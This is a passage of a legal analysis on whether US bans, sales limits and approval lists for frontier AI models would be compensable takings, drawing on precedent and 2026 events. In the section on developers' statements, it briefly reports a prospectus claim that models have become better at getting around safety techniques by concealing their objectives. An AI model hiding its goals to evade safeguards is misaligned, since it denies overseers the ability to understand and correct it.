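Takings claims have nearly always failed when the property lost less than about half its value. The Claims Court said in *Brace v. United States* (2006) that it had generally required losses well above 85 percent, although owners won with smaller losses in *Yancey* and *Florida Rock*.

An indefinite government ban on the hypothetical $400 billion developer's flagship model would eliminate 31.5 percent of the company's value, or 90 percent of the model's. The economic impact would count heavily against the developer and probably defeat its claim if a court measured the loss against the whole company, but would favor the developer if the court considered only the model. Even then, the brickyard's owner lost almost as much and was paid nothing. Whether the relevant property is the company or the model therefore matters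 at least as much under *Penn Central* as under the total-wipeout rule.

### An 18-day ban

Now suppose the ban lasts only 18 days. The model normally brings in $100 million a day, and the developer saves $40 million a day in computing and other costs while it is off. The developer loses $60 million of margin a day, or $1.08 billion in total. It has fixed costs of $50 million a day for salaries and long-term contracts, so the model's normal profit is $10 million a day.

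| What the court compares | Without the ban | With the ban | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on the model during the 18 days | $180 million | −$900 million | 600% |
| Profit on the model over a year | $3.65 billion | $2.57 billion | 30% |
| Value of the model | $140 billion | $138.92 billion | 0.77% |
| Value of the company | $400 billion | $398.92 billion | 0.27% |

The developer's loss is $1.08 billion in every row. The developer would prefer to use the first row, but *Rose Acre* warns against relying on a percentage fall in profit, and *Tahoe-Sierra* and the 2007 *Cienega* ruling do not allow a court to consider only the days of the ban. That leaves the last two rows, where the loss is proportionally far smaller than any that has supported a taking.

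A longer ban would probably cost more per day, because anyone who values this model at $140 billion must expect its sales to grow.

### Losses that the calculation leaves out

The $1.08 billion covers only sales the developer loses while the model is off. Some customers will move to a rival and stay there. The developer may also lose its lead if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. And investors may demand a higher return because they have learned that the government can shut down the company's main product, which makes it more expensive to raise money.

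Rose Acre tried to recover losses of this kind. It originally sought more than $21 million, including the cost of disinfecting hen houses, the cost of buying eggs to fill orders, and losses from disruption to its wider business. The Federal Circuit described much of this as consequential damages, which are generally not compensable, and criticized the company's expert for including them when he measured the economic impact.

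A developer could argue that some of these losses count because they lower the model's market value. A buyer on the first day of the ban would pay less for the model if customers were likely to leave, so their expected departure reduces the value of the property itself. Suppose a tenth of the customers never return, and they account for a tenth of the model's $126 billion commercial value. The loss then rises by $12.6 billion to $13.68 billion, which is 9.8 percent of the model's value and 3.4 percent of the company's. Both are still smaller than the share Rose Acre lost.

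A court would probably count the developer's lost lead over a rival only to the extent that it lowered the value of the banned model. The developer would have to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the rival's progress, which would have continued anyway. If the delay mainly hurt the developer's next model, a court that treated the banned model as the relevant property would probably ignore that harm.

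The higher cost of capital is the least likely to count, because it affects the whole company's financing and comes mainly from fear of future orders, over which the developer could sue separately if they were issued. However, if the government insists that the loss be measured against the whole company, the developer can argue that the fall in the company's share price is the right measure. No court has resolved this for an AI company. The developer would still need evidence that the order caused the fall, since share prices move for many reasons.

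### What the June 2026 shutdown cost

Anthropic has not published an estimate of what it lost when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. The prospectus for its share offering warned investors about government action. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, quotes a warning of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions." Reuters saw the prospectus before Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. But the quoted warning refers to events in February, when the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

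The prospectus described the June restrictions separately and warned that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm." Reuters gave no figure for lost revenue. If Anthropic sued, it would have to prove the amount from its own accounts.

The hypothetical loss of $60 million a day is probably much too high for Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous three months. That implies about $11.6 billion for April to June, or roughly $127 million a day from all its products. Fable had been on sale for only three days when the order arrived, so it is unlikely to have been earning close to $100 million a day.

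Mowshowitz considers 45 percent disappointing for Anthropic. He mentions unpopular Opus models, problems with how Fable retains data, and strong competition from OpenAI. The government could use each of these to argue that Anthropic lost customers for reasons other than the shutdown.

The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to isolate the effect of the shutdown by comparing its forecasts for Anthropic from before and after the order. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives these figures from June 18, while the models were still offline:

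| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in May 2027 (median) | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Market value 90 days after the share offering (median) | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| The same market value, low end of the range | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of a share offering before May 21, 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |

These are forecasts by one company, FutureSearch, not measured losses. The median forecast of Anthropic's market value rose because of SpaceX's successful share offering, which FutureSearch treats as unrelated to the shutdown. The low-end forecast, which FutureSearch gave Anthropic only a 10 percent chance of falling below, dropped by 16 percent. After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the low end to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than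 FutureSearch had forecast on June 18.

The forecasts suggest that the order mainly raised the risk of a very bad outcome without changing the most likely one. That would help a developer only a little in court. A higher risk lowers what a buyer would pay, but the developer could not claim the 16 percent drop as its loss, because that figure describes an unlikely case.

### Sales of other models and other offsets

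FutureSearch also notes that Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, ran on the older Opus and Sonnet models, and the forecast for its revenue rose slightly. Some customers who lose access to a flagship model will use the same company's older models until access returns. If such sales replace 40 percent of the invented developer's lost margin, its loss falls from $60 million to $36 million a day, or $648 million over the 18 days. That is 0.46 percent of the model's value and 0.16 percent of the company's.

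Whether a court subtracts sales of the developer's other models from its loss depends partly on how the court defines the property. If the property is the whole company, those sales count automatically. If it is only the banned model, the developer can argue that an older model is separate property, and that the government should not benefit from the company having something else to sell. The cases do not settle this. In *Penn Central* and the 2007 *Cienega* ruling, the offsets came from the government's own rules. According to the Justice Department's *CCA Assocs v. United States Opposition*, apartment owners could receive rent increases, a higher rate of return and insured loans in exchange for staying in the federal housing program.

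A ban on a model might come with benefits of this kind. The government might let the developer keep selling to approved customers, or buy access for its own agencies. It might also let the model return with a new safeguard, as it did with Fable. The developer would then resemble Maritrans with its two refitted barges, and a court would consider the cost of the safeguard, any customers lost because of it, and the sales lost while the model was unavailable.

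The Federal Circuit held in *CCA Associates* that the owner must prove the economic impact but need not prove that nothing reduced it. The government would therefore probably have to produce evidence that customers had switched to older models, and much of that evidence would be in the developer's sales records.

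## What investors could expect and why the government acted

Under *Penn Central*, a court weighs the size of the loss alongside two other factors. One is investment-backed expectations, meaning what an investor in the property could reasonably expect the law to allow. The other is the character of the government's action, meaning what kind of burden it imposed, on whom and for what purpose. Either factor can defeat a claim even when the loss is very large, and both tend to favor the government when it acts to protect national security.

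### Pesticide data and the promise of secrecy

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided a takings claim almost entirely on expectations. Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides, and it had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. In 1978 Congress let the agency consider one company's data when judging a rival's application, and disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its trade secrets.

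The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Is later use or disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about the secrecy of safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use of them for rivals without consent | Yes, unless payments from rivals cover the loss |
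| From October 1, 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use or payment, with public disclosure allowed | No |

Between 1972 and 1978, the statute gave companies an explicit guarantee, and the Court held that Monsanto could reasonably rely on it. After the 1978 law took effect, Monsanto knew the new terms and kept submitting data because it wanted to sell pesticides, so it had little basis to object when the agency did what the law allowed.

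The ruling on the oldest data is the most worrying for an AI developer. Before October 1972, no law let the agency disclose the data, and a criminal statute punished federal employees who revealed trade secrets without authority. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, still held that Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy without an express promise, because long-standing public concern about pesticides created a substantial chance that the government would one day favor disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point in an opinion reproduced by the O'Connor Institute. She objected that the majority relied on "some evidence" of a well-known agency practice of using old data for rivals' applications, without resolving whether companies had known about it.

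So the law's silence may count against the owner. But the Court's reasoning depended on the pesticide industry's long history of federal regulation, and frontier AI has no comparable history. By 1972, the federal government had regulated pesticides for about 60 years, and it had required companies to register them since 1947.

Suppose a developer gives a federal agency its weights for safety testing under a statute that promises secrecy, and the agency later passes them to a rival. The developer would be in the same position as Monsanto in 1975. The government could not defend itself by pointing out that the developer still has its own copy, because the Court held that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage of having it exclusively. If the statute had instead warned that the agency might share the weights, the developer would probably lose, provided it had a real choice about submitting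 them.

A deployment ban does not break such a promise, because no federal statute guarantees that a developer may keep selling a model. Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing, but a president can revoke an executive order at any time.

### The Federal Circuit's three questions

The Federal Circuit usually asks three questions about expectations, which it set out in *Appolo Fuels v. United States* (2004):

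- Did the owner operate in a highly regulated industry?
- Did the owner know about the problem behind the regulation when it acquired the property?
- Could the owner have reasonably anticipated the regulation, given the rules in force at that time?

Appolo Fuels acquired leases to mine coal in Tennessee, and federal officials later declared much of the land unsuitable for surface mining. The company lost its takings claim. Coal mining was already heavily regulated, and the statute that allowed such declarations was older than the leases.

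A developer that trained a model in 2025 can truthfully say that its industry was lightly regulated, at least for sales to Americans. It will have more trouble denying that it knew models could help attackers, since developers themselves have published research on that risk for years.

The main dispute would be whether the developer could have anticipated a ban. In *Commonwealth Edison Company v. United States* (2001), the Federal Circuit considered a 1992 law that made nuclear utilities help pay to clean up uranium plants the government had built for national defense. About 96 percent of the enriched uranium the plants produced between 1945 and 1970 went into weapons, but the utility still lost. A company's claim can fail even if it could not have predicted the exact rule, as long as it could have foreseen an extension of existing law as reasonably possible.

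Courts have recognized that a company can foresee some regulation without foreseeing every kind. If that standard were read broadly, it would defeat almost every claim, because some new rule is always possible. In the 2003 *Cienega Gardens* decision, the Federal Circuit accepted that federally insured housing was heavily regulated but found that the owners could not have expected Congress to cancel their right to repay their loans early. In *Philip Morris*, the tobacco companies knew that government regulated them closely but could still expect to keep their ingredient lists secret. A developer can argue that it expected testing, reporting rules and liability for harm, but not an order to withdraw a lawful product within hours.

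### Investing before and after June 2026

A court judges an owner's expectations as of the time the owner invested. For a model, the most natural date is when the developer committed the money to train it. The date a shareholder bought shares should matter less, because the company owns the model and would bring the claim.

The government would look for early signs that investors should have expected regulation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced licensing rules for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. But Biden's order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model in the United States. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department abandoned the export rule that May. A company that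 invested in late 2025 therefore had some reason to expect less federal control, although it also knew that the government had recently claimed power over exports of weights.

Since June 2026, every developer has known that the Commerce Department once used export controls to force a model offline, and that it kept the option of doing so again. Suppose the invented developer finished training its flagship model, worth $140 billion, in March 2026 at a cost of $6 billion. In November it raises $30 billion and spends part of it on a successor. If the government bans both models in 2027, the developer can argue that it did not foresee the ban when it built the flagship, even if many of its current shareholders bought their shares in November. The same argument will be much harder to make for the successor.

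The successor would not automatically lose the claim, however. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court let a landowner challenge wetlands rules that were older than his title. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion warned that a state could otherwise put "an expiration date on the Takings Clause." *Per Se Non-Takings* describes how two justices in the majority disagreed about what the holding meant. Justice O'Connor would still consider what the buyer knew or should have known, along with the rule's purpose and effects. Justice Scalia would consider only the effect on the owner.

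O'Connor's approach has had more influence, so knowledge of the June shutdown would count against the developer but would not settle the case. The developer could reply that the June order had a doubtful legal basis and lasted 18 days. If one such order were enough to defeat later claims, the government could avoid paying for future bans by issuing a single unlawful one.

### What developers have said

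The government can also use a developer's own statements to show that the developer expected control. The Federal Circuit relied on such evidence in *Good v. United States* (1999). A man bought land in the Florida Keys in 1973 under a contract that acknowledged problems in getting permission to dredge and fill. The government later refused him a permit to protect endangered animals. The court held that he could not reasonably have expected to build, even though Congress passed the Endangered Species Act shortly after he bought the land.

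Anthropic's prospectus contains much stronger warnings than that contract. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that increasingly autonomous models could take harmful actions without human intervention. It also says that its models have got better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks. The government would argue that a company that describes its product this way should have expected that officials might want to stop it.

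Investors heard similar warnings from outside the company. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the technology analyst David Linthicum, who argued that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies warn investors about remote risks because shareholders can sue over an omission, so a warning may show only that the lawyers thought something was possible. The prospectus became public in October 2026, after Anthropic had trained and released Fable, so it is little evidence of what the company expected when it invested in that model. Linthicum spoke four days after the shutdown, with the benefit of hindsight.

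Executives' 2023 testimony to Congress is more useful to the government because it is older and more specific. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models and revoke licenses when necessary. In July, Dario Amodei recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by national security experts in government. A company that asked for a power to block unsafe models would have difficulty arguing that it did not foresee the government using one.

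The developer can respond that it asked for a different power from the one the government used. Altman and Amodei described standards that would apply to developers generally. Congress did not enact them, and a company whose proposal fails may reasonably expect to operate without it. The letter to Anthropic did not rest on a published safety test that the company had failed. Testimony about a future licensing law is stronger evidence against a developer that later fails a licensing test than against one that receives an unexplained order.

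### Preventing harm or acquiring a benefit

In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court distinguished a physical invasion from a program that adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life" for the common good. Physical invasions now have their own rule, so most arguments about the character of a government action concern whether the government was preventing a harm or obtaining a benefit, and whether it spread the burden widely.

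In *Rose Acre*, the egg case, the Federal Circuit counted the goal of protecting people from salmonella strongly in the government's favor. In the 2003 *Cienega Gardens* case, Congress had kept rents low by making a small group of owners pay for housing that taxpayers could have funded, and the court treated this as a reason to find a taking. The government can still lose when its purpose is safety, as in *Yancey*, where the court found a taking even though the quarantine was meant to stop bird flu.

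A ban on a model that helps attackers break into power stations looks like harm prevention, but less clearly so if the government keeps using the model itself, as it could in the earlier example. The developer could say that the government had reserved a valuable tool for itself. The government could answer that the army also uses, and pays for, weapons that private citizens may not buy. This is a good answer if the agencies pay a fair price for the model. If they use their position as the only permitted customer to demand a 90 percent discount, the ban starts to look like a way of acquiring the model cheaply.

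The number of companies affected also matters. The owner of Grand Central complained that the landmarks law singled out a few buildings, but the Court answered that the city had designated more than 400 landmarks under a comprehensive plan. A law covering every model above a set level of danger would similarly spread the burden, and each developer would get some benefit in return because its rivals' models would also be off the market. A company that is the only one under an order may instead lose customers to its rivals. Such an order could still be fair, since only one company may have a dangerous model, but it is much harder to defend if similar models stay on sale.

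### What *Lingle* removed

*Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) limits how a developer can use the fact that rival models have the same abilities. Hoping to keep gasoline prices down, Hawaii had capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their service stations. After hearing from economists on both sides, a trial judge agreed with Chevron that the cap would not lower prices and therefore held that it was a taking.

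The Supreme Court reversed. Justice O'Connor explained that takings tests should measure how heavily a regulation burdens property and how it distributes that burden. A rule's effectiveness does not show how heavy the burden is, because a very effective rule may ruin an owner and a pointless one may cost the owner almost nothing.

A developer therefore cannot win compensation by proving that attackers can switch to another model, making the ban useless. But it can use the same evidence to show that the government placed the whole burden on one company. Under *Lingle*, a court can also still consider what kind of purpose a regulation serves, as the Federal Circuit did four years later in *Rose Acre*. A rule's purpose is not always easy to separate from whether the rule achieves it, and both sides would try to exploit this.

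### Gold mines in wartime

Courts have been especially reluctant to find a taking when the government invokes national security. They often cite the *Legal Tender Cases* of 1870, where the Supreme Court said that an embargo or a war may make valuable property almost worthless, and that nobody had thought the government must pay for the loss.

In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar idea to gold mines. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to stop operating, so that their equipment and workers would be available for the war. The owners kept possession of the mines, and the board lifted the order in 1945. The owners later sued for the loss of their right to mine while the order was in force.

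The Court found no taking because the government had not occupied or used the mines, and because war may require sacrifices that would be intolerable in peacetime. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that closing the mines had the same practical consequences for the owners as temporarily taking possession of them.

This precedent would help the government if it ordered developers to stop training during a war to free chips and electricity for military use. It is less relevant to a ban on a dangerous model, because the gold mines were not dangerous and the board only wanted their resources for more urgent uses. The order also covered a whole class of mines. The Court relied heavily on the war, so the case offers limited support for a ban during peacetime competition with China.

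### An idle nuclear plant

*Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988) is closer to a deployment ban because it concerned an expensive new technology that the government decided was too dangerous to use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988), Allied-General began building a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1971 to reprocess spent nuclear fuel. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which terrorists or foreign governments could use in weapons. The company had a construction permit but needed another license to operate the plant. In November 1971 federal regulators let it keep building "at their own risk" while they reviewed the environmental effects.

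In April 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely, to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of its licensing proceedings on reprocessing that December. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the owners never asked the Commission to reopen their application. They sued instead for $500 million, according to the Claims Court's opinion in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*.

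The Federal Circuit rejected the claim for two independent reasons. First, nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. Second, the owners had built the plant under a statute that made a license necessary and required the Commission to consider national security. The court said that because nuclear technology was so new and frightening, the owners could not assume the government would ignore a danger just because nobody had foreseen it at the start. Officials had encouraged them to build but never promised them a license.

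The public safety argument would be very useful to the government against an AI developer, because it does not depend on a licensing system. But the argument is weaker now. The court relied on *Keystone*, the 1987 coal case, and in 1992 *Lucas* held that a legislature cannot avoid paying for a total loss of land just by saying it is preventing harm. *Lucas* concerned land, so the argument may survive for other property. A court today would more likely give safety great weight in *Penn Central* balancing than treat it as a complete defense.

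The argument about the license is still sound, but it does not apply to a model that its developer could lawfully release without a license. Allied-General never had permission to reprocess fuel, while Anthropic was already selling Fable when the order arrived. If Congress passed a licensing law, a developer that trained a model afterwards would be in much the same position as Allied-General, even if officials had urged it to build the model.

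The Atomic Energy Act also shows that Congress can treat a ban and a takeover differently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Act lets the Commission refuse a license for security reasons but expressly requires compensation if the Commission occupies or operates a private nuclear facility.

### Frozen stock options

In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), the Federal Circuit denied compensation for property that had lost all its value. Chris Paradissiotis, a citizen of Cyprus, held options to buy 2,250 shares of the American company Coastal at $20.91 each. He was also a director of a company that the Libyan government controlled. In 1991 the Treasury listed him as an agent of Libya and froze his assets in the United States. It refused to let him exercise the options, which expired in March 1997.

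Paradissiotis accepted that the freeze was lawful. He argued that the Treasury should have let him exercise the options and then frozen the proceeds, which would have kept the money out of Libya's reach without destroying the options' value. The court answered that sanctions are meant to put economic pressure on their targets and would hardly work if those targets could collect compensation.

He received the options in 1985, before the sanctions existed, but the court judged his expectations as of 1990. By then the sanctions had been in force for four years and he was serving on the board of the Libyan-controlled company, so he had exposed himself to a known risk.

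The government could use this reasoning against a developer that trained a model in 2025 and released it in July 2026, arguing that the relevant date was the release, by which time the developer knew what had happened to Fable. The comparison with Paradissiotis is only partly convincing. He could learn from published regulations exactly what he would lose because of his position, while a developer that releases a model may be unable to know whether officials will object. Paying compensation also would not defeat the purpose of banning a dangerous model, because the ban is not meant to punish the model's owner.

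The court described its security principle as covering losses to "contract-based interests and expectations," which fits stock options better than model weights. It also cited its own earlier view that the Libyan rules "substantially advance" national security. Three years later, in *Lingle*, the Supreme Court rejected that phrase as a test for takings, but the lower court's main argument about sanctions does not depend on it. The lower court has also kept its deference in foreign affairs. In *Alimanestianu v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit rejected an argument that *Horne*, the raisin case, had overruled its precedent on claims against Libya.

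### Whether expectations can defeat a total loss

In *TakeTok*, a student article about the law that threatened to ban TikTok, Marien argues that owners should lose challenges to security bans even when a ban destroys all of a product's value. He writes mainly about foreign apps. But he also says any American company doing business abroad should expect regulation that could amount to a total ban, and every leading AI developer fits that description.

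Marien would treat security as part of the expectations factor rather than as a complete defense. He would ask whether the government has pursued the same goal before, and whether this kind of business should expect the method it used. The government has long pursued security and long used import bans, so he concludes that a company like TikTok could not reasonably expect to escape a ban. Even for a total loss, he would deny compensation if the owner's expectations were weak. Otherwise, he argues, the government would have to compensate drug dealers whenever it outlawed a new drug.

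*Monsanto* gives Marien some support, because the Court found the expectations factor "so overwhelming" for some of the data that it did not need to weigh anything else. But Monsanto submitted that later data knowing the terms. Marien's other cases also tend to involve unusual notice. Allied-General needed a license, and the South Carolina companies that lost their video poker machines were in the gambling business, which states have always policed. Marien also misdescribes Allied-General's Barnwell facility as a power plant that the Carter and Reagan administrations shut down. It was a reprocessing plant, and Reagan lifted the ban on reprocessing, so the case is weaker support for denying compensation after a permanent total loss.

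His test also depends on how broadly a court describes what the government did. If the court describes the goal as "national security" and the method as "a ban," there is a precedent for nearly everything. A more specific description gives a different answer for AI. During the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, but Americans could still buy and use it at home. That history gave developers reason to expect limits on foreign access to powerful software, but much less reason to expect a ban on sales to Americans.

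Marien recognizes that the government could use security as a pretext, so he would require officials to identify the specific threat and explain how the ban addresses it. The safeguard is sensible, but it comes close to asking whether a regulation is effective, an inquiry that *Lingle* removed from takings law. It would also have been a problem for the government in June 2026 if, as Axios's source said, officials at first demanded Fable's withdrawal without explaining the threat.

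A court can deny the drug dealer's claim without a rule that expectations always outweigh other factors. The product is harmful, the ban applies to everyone, and drug sellers have long known that governments prohibit drugs. A developer with a lawful general-purpose product has a better case on at least the last point. Marien's argument is persuasive for a foreign app from a rival country and fairly persuasive for an American model's foreign customers, but weak for an American developer's sales at home.

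### The deployment ban under both factors

Two versions of the ban on the $140 billion model show how much the facts matter:

| | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer invested | 2025 | 2027, after a licensing law |
| Who is covered | One company, while similar models stay on sale | Every model that fails a published test |
| Evidence of danger | Disputed, with little explanation | Detailed, from several independent tests |
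| Government's own use | Agencies keep the model at a steep discount | None |
| Customers affected | Everyone, including Americans | Foreign customers only |
| Duration | Indefinite | Six months |

In the weak version, the developer would almost certainly lose. It trained the model knowing that it might not get a license, and the government applied a general safety rule. Even if the ban became permanent and wiped out the model's entire value, the government could rely on *Allied-General*.

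In the strong version, both factors favor the developer, but its chances still depend on the unit of property the court uses. The developer has perhaps an even chance of winning if the court considers the 90 percent loss on the model, but would probably lose if the court considers the 31.5 percent loss to the whole company.

A real dispute would probably fall between these versions. Suppose the developer invested in 2025 and the order names only its model, but government tests show convincingly that the model can carry out attacks that rival models cannot. The developer's expectations were reasonable, but the government is preventing a serious harm and has a good reason for singling out one company. Most courts would probably deny compensation here, even for a 90 percent loss. The developer's chances would improve considerably if it could show that a safeguard had removed the danger and the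 government had kept the ban anyway.

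## Restrictions on who may buy or use a model

Federal rules may deprive a developer of much of its business even if it can still own, run and sell its model. The government might bar certain customers, such as foreign nationals, or allow sales only to buyers on an approved list. It might bar certain uses, such as searching other companies' software for weaknesses. It might also require the developer to supply the model to someone at a price officials set.

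A duty to supply raises a different legal question from the other restrictions because it takes away the developer's right to exclude, at least for the customer it must serve. *Cedar Point* was decided on the basis of that right. A developer that may not sell to foreigners can still refuse any customer.

### What limits on sales cost

The invented developer's newest model is worth $140 billion, and $126 billion of that comes from selling it commercially. Suppose each of the following orders is permanent and every dollar of sales contributes equally to that value:

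| Order | Share of sales lost | Loss on the model | Loss on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales to foreign nationals | 60% | 54% | 18.9% |
| No use for cybersecurity work | 5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Sales to 20 approved buyers only | 90% | 81% | 28.4% |

A court would apply *Penn Central* balancing to all of these orders because the government acquires nothing under them and the developer keeps some sales.

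The bar on foreign nationals causes a large loss, but the developer had some reason to expect it because exporters of sensitive technology have long needed licenses. A bar on sales to American hospitals might cost the developer much less but be harder to foresee. If the developer had already signed contracts with the barred customers, it could claim those contracts as the property taken. The government would reply, as in *Omnia*, that it had ended the contracts without taking them for itself.

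The ban on cybersecurity work costs the developer the least and is the easiest to defend as preventing harm. The cost depends on how precisely the developer can enforce the ban, because a filter that blocks hacking requests may also reject harmless programming questions and drive customers away. If Congress instead made it a crime for customers to use any model for such work, the developer would probably have no claim, like the airport screening company Huntleigh.

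An approved list bars the developer from selling to anyone officials have not approved, whereas sales are usually allowed unless prohibited. If the list has only 20 buyers, the developer loses nearly as much as it would under a deployment ban, but the remaining sales would defeat a claim of total loss. A court might also decline to measure the loss until the developer had asked officials to approve more buyers and received a final decision.

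### Eagle feathers

The main precedent on losing the right to sell is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a ban on selling the feathers of protected birds. The plaintiffs traded in Native American artifacts, some partly made of feathers. Federal law let people keep feathers obtained before the birds became protected, but Interior Department regulations prohibited selling them. The government had already prosecuted two of the traders. A lower court ruled for the plaintiffs, partly because it doubted that Congress could constitutionally ban sales of these older feathers.

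The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. It accepted that the ban served a purpose because nobody can reliably tell a feather's age, so poachers could pass off new feathers as old. The traders proposed documents and appraisals instead, but the Court said Congress could choose the method it found most effective.

Justice William Brennan reasoned that the ban was not a taking because it did not force the traders to surrender their artifacts, and nobody had physically invaded or restrained the artifacts. He compared ownership to a bundle of rights and wrote that destroying one "strand" is not a taking if the owner has a full bundle. He considered it crucial that the traders could still possess and transport the artifacts, give them away or leave them to their heirs. They might also charge the public to see them.

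Brennan called the loss of future profits "a slender reed" for a takings claim because courts are not especially good at predicting profits. He also cited Prohibition-era cases in which the Court had let Congress ban the sale of alcohol that owners already had in stock. In one, a brewer could still export its beer or sell it for purposes other than drinking, but Brennan admitted that the ban had been commercially crippling.

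### A developer that may use its model but not sell it

The analogy with feathers supports the government's position fairly well. A developer that may not sell access to its model can still use it to write software, do research and train a successor. It may also be able to sell products made with the model's help, much as the traders could charge admission to see their artifacts. These uses are probably worth far more than such an exhibition. Brennan also distinguished *Mahon*, where the coal company could not physically remove its coal. A ban on sales would still let the developer run its model as much as it likes.

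The developer can point to some differences, however. The traders could still give their feathers to anyone, but an order meant to keep a dangerous model away from certain people would have to ban free access too. The developer's lost profits may also be less speculative, because if it has sold the model for a year, it can show a court its actual revenue and signed contracts.

The Court has since found that losing a single right can sometimes be a taking. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), Congress had required very small shares of Native American land to pass to the tribe when their owners died. The owners kept their other rights, but the Court found a taking because the law practically abolished their right to leave the land to their heirs. Three justices thought this decision limited *Andrus* to its facts, and three others disagreed in a separate opinion.

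*Hodel* does not help a developer much, because *Andrus* dealt directly with the right to sell. The better argument is that *Andrus* does not rule out a taking on other facts. Brennan wrote that these cases call for judgment as much as logic, and he held only that the ban "in this case" was not a taking. A developer could still win under *Penn Central* if it had lost 90 percent of a model's value, had invested before anyone proposed the restriction and was the only company subject to it. Losing the right to sell would not be enough without all of those facts.

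### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government came closest to an approved list with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

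OpenAI began the limited release on June 26. According to Quartz (2026), the company planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer." Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the administration then cleared a broad launch, which took place on July 9. The restriction lasted 13 days.

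OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objects to making this process a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. But OpenAI said it was cooperating because it believed this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

These statements would hurt OpenAI in a suit for compensation. A company that accepts a delay because it expects a better result has made a business decision, and the government would quote the statements to show that OpenAI was free to refuse the delay.

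The small size of the loss is another obstacle to a takings claim. If a similar limit cut the invented developer's $60 million daily margin by 90 percent for 13 days, the developer would lose $702 million, or about 0.5 percent of the model's value.

### Who chose the buyers

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use new frontier models. Until then, developers had chosen their own early users, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar cybersecurity program, Daybreak. One source expected that future limited releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. That week the administration had also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, which a source said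 would put the White House in charge of approving access.

A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official described testing and meetings with government experts as voluntary and told CNBC that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

Both accounts may be partly right. A developer could formally choose its partners after officials have made clear which names they would oppose. The official's denial supports the government's defense that nobody compelled the developer to do anything. But if a developer relied on that denial, added a bank that officials had not approved, and received an export control order the next day, it would have much better evidence of compulsion than OpenAI has.

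### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The administration had already tried another way to separate a developer from its customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

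On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk," a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also declared that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even for unrelated work.

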